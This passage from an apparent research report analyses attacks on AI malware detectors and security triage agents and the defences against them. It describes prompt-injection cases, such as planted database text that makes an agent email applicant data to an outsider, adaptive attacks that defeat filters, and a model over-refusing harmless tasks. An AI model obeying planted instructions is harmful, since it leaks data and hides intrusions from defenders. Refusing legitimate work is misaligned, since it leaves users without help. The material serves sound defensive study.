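Most real attackers fall somewhere in between. They can keep using a disguise that works, even though they don't find the best one for every file. If the 5% of files that a detector misses share an obvious feature, the attacker can copy it, but if those files are unrelated, one success is little help with the next file. The National Academies expect AI agents to make it easier to test corner cases, so weaknesses that hardly affect a test score may become easier to find.

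### Attack and drift together

The company in the earlier example scans a million files a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Now suppose that half of the malicious files come from attackers whose changes defeat 80% of detections. (This figure and the others below are made up for illustration.)

The detector still catches 95% of the 50 unmodified files, or 47.5 on an average day. It would also have caught 47.5 of the 50 modified files, but 80% of those now evade it, so it catches only 9.5. In total it catches 57 of the 100 malicious files, and its detection rate falls from 95% to 57%. There are still about 1,000 false alarms, so only 57 of about 1,057 alarms are real, or 5.4%.

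In general, if $d$ is the detection rate without an attack, $q$ the share of malware that attackers modify and $a$ the attack success rate, the new detection rate is

$$D = d(1-q) + dq(1-a) = d(1-qa)$$

Suppose that concept drift alone would cut $d$ to 70%. If drift doesn't affect the attack's success rate, adding the attack lowers detection to $0.7 \times (1 - 0.5 \times 0.8) = 42\%$. But McFadden and colleagues found that attacks tend to work better on older detectors. If drift raises the success rate from 80% to 90%, detection falls to $0.7 \times (1 - 0.5 \times 0.9) = 38.5\%$.

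| Situation | Unmodified files caught (of 50) | Modified files caught (of 50) | Detection rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack or drift | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95% | 8.7% |
| Drift only | 35 | 35 | 70% | 6.5% |
| Attack only | 47.5 | 9.5 | 57% | 5.4% |
| Both, without interaction | 35 | 7 | 42% | 4.0% |
| Both, with more successful attacks | 35 | 3.5 | 38.5% | 3.7% |

In the first row, "modified" files are those the attackers would have modified; the same goes for the row on drift.

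In this example, drift alone lowers detection by 25 percentage points, and the attack alone lowers it by 38. Without any interaction, the two together would lower it by 53 points rather than 63, because attackers gain nothing by disguising malware that the detector already misses. The interaction adds only 3.5 points, so most of the harm comes from having both problems at once rather than from one making the other worse.

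The table also holds the number of false alarms constant. If harmless software changed enough to double that number, the share of alarms that are real would fall to 1.9% in the last row.

### Why a second detector helps less than expected

A company might install two detectors, A and B, and raise an alarm if either flags a file. The chance that both miss a malicious file is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses})$$

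If two detectors each miss 5% of malware and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same malware in $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$ of cases. Current models of layered defence still use this shortcut. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), for example, multiplies the miss rates of all the layers, assuming they fail independently.

If an attacker has already crafted a file to pass detector A, its chance of passing A is 100%. Its chance of also passing the second detector is the transfer rate, which averaged 43.3% in the REPLICANT experiments. At that rate, the file gets past both detectors 43.3% of the time, about 173 times as often as it would if the detectors' errors were independent.

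The choice of rule matters as well. The table assumes that each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files, again independently:

| When the company raises an alarm | Ordinary malware missed | Chance that a file crafted to pass A gets through | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either detector flags the file | 0.25% | 43.3% | About 2,000 |
| Both detectors flag the file | 9.75% | 100% | About 1 |

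Requiring agreement almost eliminates false alarms, but then an attacker has to fool only one detector.

Transfer rates varied widely around the average. The hardest target for McFadden and colleagues was DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning. When the attacker's substitute differed from DRMD in design, features and training period, only 4.2% of finished apps got past it. A very different second detector can therefore stop most ready-made files. It is less effective against repeated attempts, since the attack policy got 41.1% of malware past DRMD when allowed up to twenty.

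Different security products also miss some of the same attacks when nobody has tailored an attack to them. The product-testing company NSS Labs tried up to 1,711 exploits (pieces of code or data that take advantage of software flaws) on 37 products. *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) reports that a single network device missed 5.8% of exploits on average, and that 0.8% got past both devices in a pair, compared with about 0.3% if their failures had been independent. Antivirus products on users' computers missed 45.4% singly and 26.0% in pairs, though that test used only 43 exploits.

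Average miss rates understate the risk to a company facing an attacker who chooses exploits selectively. Nine firewalls missed an average of 4.0% of 1,711 exploits. If their failures were independent, about $1{,}711 \times 0.04^9$ exploits would get past all nine, which is effectively none, but eight did. An attacker who knew one of those eight could have used it without knowing which of the nine firewalls the victim had bought. Frei blamed the shared failures on vendors' reliance on the same sources of threat information.

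Another reason is that products share software. *MalDICT* (2023) lists 11 antivirus products in its dataset that used the BitDefender engine to some degree, often alongside their own technology. Installing two of them may add less protection than their different names suggest.

But combining products can work very well against ordinary malware. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) tested antivirus engines on 1,599 malicious files from decoy machines. With the six worst engines excluded, none of the other 26 caught every file, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs did. The worst pair missed less than 1% of the malware, while the worst single engine missed more. Nobody had adapted these files to get past a particular pair, which probably explains much of the contrast with the crafted apps. Even so, *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (2012), which analyzed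 the same data, found some files that were about as hard for the ten best engines as for all of them.

Language models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choices would match 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, so replacing two models with better ones could make their remaining errors more alike.

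*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5% right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one.

Neither study used security data. A verdict of "malicious" or "harmless" has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong about a file always agree. A defender needs to know how often models fail on the same files. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, offer some evidence that false alarms overlap much less. They gave five models logs from 51 scenarios. In the simplified version of the logs, 350 false alarms were each raised by only one or two models, and 19 by four or more. Combining models could therefore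 remove many false alarms.

But in 18 of those 19 shared errors, the models relied heavily on names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". Attackers can choose the names of their own files and tasks. If several models treat an alarming name as evidence of an attack, an ordinary name might also lead several of them to classify malicious activity as harmless, although the study didn't test this.

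### Repeated attempts

If each of $n$ independent tries succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-s)^n$, the same formula used earlier for at least one attempt. The best text-based tricks in Cisco Talos's tests worked in about 35% of runs. At that rate, ten independent tries would succeed at least once $1-0.65^{10} = 98.7\%$ of the time. A criminal who sends one email to each of ten companies has the same chance of fooling at least one of their models, if the results are independent.

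An attacker's repeated attempts are often not independent. Submitting an identical file to a detector like EMBER ten times is no better than submitting it once. A trick may work on a language model reliably in some files and hardly ever in others. Suppose it works 60% of the time on half of the files and 10% of the time on the rest. The average success rate is 35%, but ten tries on a randomly chosen file succeed at least once only about 83% of the time, compared with about 99% if the rate were 35% on every file. If the trick always works on 35% of files and never on the others, ten tries are no better than one.

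REPLICANT's results also differ from the simple calculation. Twenty independent tries with a 43.3% chance each would get practically every file through, but the policy got 78.8% through, and some malware remained hard to disguise after many tries. The comparison is rough because the policy adds more code after each failure, so its early tries are less likely to succeed than a finished app.

Failed attacks can also alert the defender. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, argues that a failed attempt does an attacker little harm unless it exposes their techniques or the machines they use. More attempts make exposure more likely, and defenders can quickly share what they find.

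Let $c$ be the chance that a failed try leads the defender to block the attacker for good. The attacker gets another try only after failing without being blocked, which has probability $r=(1-s)(1-c)$. The chance of success within $n$ tries is then

$$s\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

With $s = 35\%$ and ten tries, a 10% chance of being blocked after each failure cuts the attacker's overall chance of success from 98.7% to 84%, and a 50% chance cuts it to 52%. Noticing failed attempts therefore helps even if the model doesn't improve, but it doesn't stop attackers from practicing on a private copy that sends no data to the vendor.

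### Misses that nobody counts

In the example with an attack but no drift, the detector misses 43 malicious files a day. The company's analysts see only the 57 it catches, down from 95 before the attack. They can't tell from the alarms alone whether 40% of the attackers have gone away or found a way past the detector, so a manager could easily report the drop as good news.

The company's own estimate of its detection rate may be just as misleading. If later investigations uncover only 5 of the 43 missed files, the company will know of 62 attacks, 57 of which its detector caught. Its detection rate will appear to be 92%, when it is really 57%. If the company then labels every file that raised no alarm as harmless and trains its next detector on those labels, that detector will learn the same mistake from the other 38.

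Researchers have a milder version of this problem. They know which test files are malicious, so they can count misses, but a model that misses an attack often produces no explanation to examine. Partly for this reason, Anand and colleagues analyzed overlapping errors only for false alarms, so it is unclear whether the models they studied shared misses as rarely as they shared false alarms.

### Too little trust and too much

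Analysts at the company used to find one real attack in about every 12 alarms. With the adversarial attack and drift combined, they find one in about 27, which gives them more reason to ignore the alarms. Interviews and similar studies link large numbers of erratic alerts to fatigue and worse decisions, according to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), but few experiments have tested how analysts respond to different signals of confidence.

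People can also trust a system too much, overlooking problems it fails to flag and acting on its wrong advice. Psychologists call this automation bias. Its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The National Academies add that generative AI has no clear guarantees about its behaviour, which can lead users to overestimate its reliability.

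Microsoft tested for both problems in a randomised trial of its AI agent for phishing reports. In the trial, 167 security analysts each judged 25 real emails (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*). One group worked without AI. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and knew that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. A third group got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved.

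The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted errors. He reversed some verdicts and attached plausible explanations, for example by giving a fake Microsoft 365 message the explanation for a genuine one. The table compares analysts who saw the verdicts with those who worked without AI:

| Email and AI verdict | Analysts' error | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, AI correct | Called it harmless | 12% | 18% |
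| Malicious, AI wrong | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, AI correct | Called it malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, AI wrong | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |

Only the second and third rows show statistically significant differences. Analysts relied on the agent when it called an email harmless, which helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. They didn't simply accept its "malicious" verdicts.

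If the first two rows are accurate, analysts with AI miss fewer malicious emails overall only if the agent wrongly clears less than about 17% of them. Above that rate, they would do better without it. This threshold is uncertain because the small benefit in the first row may be due to chance. It also ignores the time the agent saves and its help with harmless emails. But an attacker who can mislead the agent more often could push its error rate above the threshold without changing how the analysts work.

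Keeping a human in charge of the final decision doesn't automatically prevent this. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of another triage assistant, researchers told analysts to treat the assistant's output as support for their own judgement. The analysts in Microsoft's trial also made the final decision, and they knew the agent made mistakes. Explanations don't necessarily help either. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone.

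Outside the trial, Microsoft's product closes emails that the agent judges harmless, so no analyst reviews them. Bono supports this because reviewing them takes time and analysts usually agree with the agent. The trial's results suggest that the case for closing them automatically depends on how often someone fools the agent. Suppose the agent wrongly clears 20 of 100 malicious emails. Closing them automatically lets all 20 through, but analysts who missed 46% of them would catch about 11. If an attacker raised the agent's misses to 60, the same analysts would catch about 32.

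## Limiting the harm when a model is fooled

Companies can also accept that someone will sometimes fool their model, and change what an attacker can see, submit or gain. Raff and colleagues think this is usually a better use of money than training a robust model, one that adversaries can't easily subvert. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

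### When a robust model is worth its cost

Their cost model compares an ordinary model of accuracy $A$ with a robust one of accuracy $A - z$. Let $p$ be the share of all inputs that are adversarial. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is worth having only when

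$$z < pA$$

If ordinary accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate to be worth using. This threshold ignores the cost of training, and including it would make robustness even less attractive.

At the company that scans a million files a day, 50 of them disguised malware, $p$ is only 0.005%, so the formula allows the robust model at most about 50 extra mistakes a day. But a missed attack usually costs far more than a false alarm. If it costs a hundred times as much, the limit rises to about 5,000 extra mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms. The company's analysts already get 1,095 alarms a day and couldn't handle 5,000 more, so a model can be within the formula's limit and still be unusable.

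Raff and colleagues judge evasion to be a realistic threat to the average company, but not poisoning. The judgement about poisoning doesn't apply to antivirus vendors, which train on files from strangers. Raff and colleagues also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' software, which include many security vendors.

The argument of Raff and colleagues is strongest where the vulnerable model wasn't needed. Fraudsters in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to fool a government facial-recognition system that validated invoices, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, which a fake face can't replace.

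### An email filter, an antivirus product and a triage agent

A hosted email filter runs on the provider's servers, so the provider has some control over what senders learn. Researchers imitated Proofpoint's filter using metadata the product left in the emails it processed. Removing such data deprives imitators of training examples, but it also makes it harder for customers to work out why the filter blocked a message. Attackers can also open an account with the same provider and see which of their emails arrive. Citing the company's own response, Raff and colleagues thought Proofpoint needed no particular remedy because the researchers hadn't attacked the other parts of its detection system.

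Antivirus software is harder to protect in this way because attackers can buy a copy and test it in private. Hiding the score does little, since MalGuise worked almost as well with only verdicts. Raff and colleagues accept that robust machine learning was one of the few viable remedies for the Cylance bypass. They also recommend regular retraining, so that attacks stop working before attackers get much use from them. But in McFadden and colleagues' tests, monthly retraining on new apps did little to stop the attacks.

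Raff and colleagues' approach can also be applied to AI triage, which they don't discuss. An intruder seldom sees a triage agent's verdict, though they may be able to rent the same language model and practise on it. A company also can't stop strangers from putting text in its logs, since anyone can attempt to log in and failed attempts are recorded. It has more control over the consequences of a wrong verdict. If the agent can close alerts, text that gets it to label a file harmless can hide an intrusion. The attacker gains very little from the same text if the agent can only move alerts up the queue, but analysts then still have to look at every alert.

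Raff and colleagues also recommend that companies have experts check a random sample of the model's verdicts, to estimate an upper limit on the rate of successful attacks. This works poorly when attacks are rare. In the earlier example, attackers raise the number of missed files to 43 a day. If experts checked a random 1,000 of the files the detector passed each day, they would find a missed one about every 23 days. If they found no malware in one day's sample, they could conclude only that the detector had probably missed fewer than 3,000 files that day. Checking files that score just below the threshold, or that look unlike older ones, should find more misses per hour of work, but it wouldn't give an unbiased estimate of the total.

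### Safeguards around the model

| Measure | What it blocks | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding scores and limiting queries | Searches guided by the score, and imitation of the model | Customers get less explanation, and heavy users reach the limit | Attacks prepared on a private copy or a substitute |
| Combining unlike detectors | Files crafted against only one of them | More false alarms, if either detector can raise one | Inputs that fool both |
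| Fixed rules for critical actions | Particular disasters, such as blocking the company's own mail server | Staff have to write the rules and keep them current | Anything the rules don't cover |
| Sandboxing | Damage outside the isolated environment | Delay and computing power | Misuse of any connection the sandbox allows |
| Human approval | Actions based on a single wrong output | Analysts' time | Errors that the analyst also makes |
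| Least privilege | Actions outside the agent's permissions | Staff have to do more of the work | Misuse of the permissions the agent has |
| Quarantine of new training data | Poisoned files that a later scan exposes | The detector learns about new malware later | Poison that still looks clean after the wait |

A query limit has to be very low to help much. REPLICANT used an average of 7.4 queries per app, so a limit of 20 or 30 would have stopped few of its successful attacks.

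Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. Telling an agent not to do something doesn't replace limiting its permissions. In Shah's experiment with poisoned logs, some models ran the attacker's commands even when told only to investigate and report. They couldn't have done so without a tool for running commands.

Sandboxes have a similar gap. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent's sandbox allows outgoing email, planted text can still get the agent to send sensitive data in a plausible message. Fixed rules can even help an intruder. If an agent is never allowed to isolate the mail server, it can't cut off someone who has broken into that server, so it's probably better to require a human decision than to forbid the action.

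Human approval helps only if the approver has better evidence than the model's summary. Analysts in Microsoft's trial missed 46% of the malicious emails that the AI had wrongly cleared.

Raff and colleagues propose protecting training data by digitally signing each file together with its label, which would reveal any later change to either. This would catch an intruder who edits a vendor's database, but not Yang and colleagues' copies of WannaCry, which would arrive with the wrong label already attached. Holding new files for a month and then rescanning them gives antivirus companies time to correct their verdicts, but malware changes so quickly that the delay leaves a detector noticeably out of date. Keeping older, trusted versions of the data is cheaper and lets the vendor undo the damage once someone finds the poisoned data.

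### Separating instructions from data

The best-known design for keeping a language model's instructions separate from the data it reads is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to check a suspicious script and isolate the computer if the script is malicious:

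1. A "privileged" model reads the analyst's request and a list of the available tools, but not the script. It writes a short program: fetch the script, get a verdict, then isolate the computer or close the alert.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs this program and makes all the calls to tools.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the script. It has no tools and can only return a value in a set format, in this case "malicious" or "harmless".
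4. The interpreter labels the value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits the labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies. It might refuse, for example, to send a report to an address that came from the script.

An attacker who writes a request for the company's passwords into a comment in the script now achieves nothing, because the program has no step for sending them and the model that reads the comment can't add one.

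But the design protects a triage agent's actions much better than its judgement. The comment can still cause the quarantined model to answer "harmless", and the program will then close the alert as planned. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that attackers can influence the quarantined model's output in this way. CaMeL labels the verdict as coming from untrusted material, but in triage every verdict does, so a policy that rejected such verdicts would reject all of them.

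Two-model designs also suit some investigations badly because, according to the same paper, they can't handle tasks in which the untrusted data specifies the steps. An agent does such a task when it repairs a fault by following a procedure in a log or document. Shah's attack relied on fake procedures of this kind.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found another gap, which arises when several agents work together. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, one sent notifications and one coordinated the other two. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but an attacker had planted text in the database asking for a copy to go to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator treated this text as data. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which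 took the whole message as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels for talking to each other, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains material from a tool. They tested it with five models on 949 attacks each:

| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
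|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The first figure comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may just have been too weak. The test also can't show how often attackers would make a triage model give a wrong verdict.

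Both defenses made agents worse at their tasks. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. Success rates fell partly because the planning model has to write a program for handling data it hasn't seen.

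CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, checks the plan before anything runs. It converts the program into a map of every path the program could take, and a verification tool tests each path against rules such as this one:

$$\text{Always}\big(\text{isolate host} \Rightarrow \text{approval requested earlier}\big)$$

If a plan fails, the planning model gets a description of the offending path and tries again. The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for a security operations agent, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this difference because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

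The rule above only requires the plan to ask for approval, so the isolation tool itself must also wait for the answer. Another rule requires isolation on every path. This stops a plan from omitting it, but would also reject the sensible plan in the example, which isolates the computer only if the script is malicious. Checking a plan also can't determine whether an alert is real.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar design, offers a sound formal guarantee for agents that can write arbitrary programs.

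### Defences against attackers who adapt

Most other defences try to make the model ignore planted instructions or to filter them out. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get round a model's restrictions). Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally tested with fixed lists of known attacks or generic attack software. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. In one method, a language model proposes variations of the planted text, software tries them on the defended system, and the next round starts from the most successful ones.

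The table shows some of the prompt-injection results. The rates are shares of test scenarios in which the attack worked.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
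| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Also a filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

A fixed list of attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against the first two, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. More than 500 people took part in a competition to break the defences. Collectively, they succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

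These attackers had a lot of computing power and could see the filters' confidence scores. An intruder attacking one company's triage agent would get much less feedback. But many companies use the same few models and filters, so an attacker can search for a working attack elsewhere and then use it on the real target. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Filters would probably stop most of the criminals who copied FRUITSHELL's comment word for word. CaMeL was not among the 12 defences.

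### How resistant current models are

AI developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, their reports on testing new models. Newer models are harder to fool. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) calls the model significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

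TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, but more often when the attack came through tools or outside content. A triage agent gets nearly all its material from those sources.

The number of attempts also matters. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, now an old model, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, 200 would almost always have been enough, so some cases were evidently much harder than others.

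Adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario, according to Digital Applied (2026), a blog summary of the system card. A buyer needs to know whether 0.41% is the share of scenarios that anyone broke within 200 attempts or the share of individual attempts that succeeded. The first would mean the model is very resistant, but if the second is correct, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time.

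These tests are also an imperfect guide to triage. An agent that never follows planted commands may still accept a false account of what a program does, as Gemini did when Choi and colleagues disguised malware as a security product. Models can also be too cautious. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

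### The proof that guardrails can always fail

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), by the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, argues that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

It first assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length. Infinitely many prompts then break the owner's policy, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. For any large number $n$, only finitely many programs have length $n$ or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so some forbidden prompts can't be the output of any program that short.

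If a checker could prove this about a particular prompt, someone could write a program that searches all prompts and proofs and outputs the first prompt for which it finds such a proof. The only part of this program that depends on $n$ is the number itself, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 20 bits for $n$ = 1,000,000. The program is therefore shorter than $n$ bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't prove the statement, even though it is true.

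Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. That last step is debatable, because the statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful, and a guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about it. For example, a system that refused every prompt would let no adversarial prompt through, though it would be useless. Vassilev also gives a version of the argument for real models, whose prompts have a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but far too large to test them all.

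Even if the conclusion is right, defenders can't learn from it how hard the successful prompts are to find, and Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding them. An attacker who can test 1,000 variations of an attack a second needs a fraction of a second to find one that works if one in ten does, but about 32 years on average if one in a trillion does. Encryption relies on the same difficulty, since a key that unlocks the message always exists but is impractical to find by guessing. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues are more informative than the proof about the defences they tested, because the researchers found attacks that worked.

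The proof is also about what a system can recognise, not what it has permission to do. A triage model with no access to user accounts can't lock them, whatever input it receives.

### Repairs and official advice

Programmers can usually fix an ordinary software bug by changing the faulty lines, testing the program and sending customers an update. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of industry, academic and government experts, explains that a model's weaknesses come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training method, not from faulty lines of code. Removing a weakness may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at its normal work, and some weaknesses can't be removed at all.

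A fix may not last, because a company that constantly retrains its model may remove a weakness by accident and later bring it back. A fix for one customer's adapted version may also not work for another's. It can be unclear what counts as a weakness. Sunglasses make facial recognition harder, for example, but few people wear them to attack it. Musser and colleagues expect companies to keep using models with known weaknesses and to focus on limiting the damage.

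NIST drew a similar conclusion from Vassilev's work in a June 2026 statement. It asks developers and organisations that use AI to keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers to find. The advice covers AI in general and gives no way for a company to tell when it has reached that point.

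A team that uses AI triage could do the search by regularly planting false claims in test files and logs and counting how many the agent accepts as true. Recovery is harder to arrange. To reopen the alerts that a fooled agent closed, the team needs the original evidence and a record of what the agent read, both stored where the agent can't change them.
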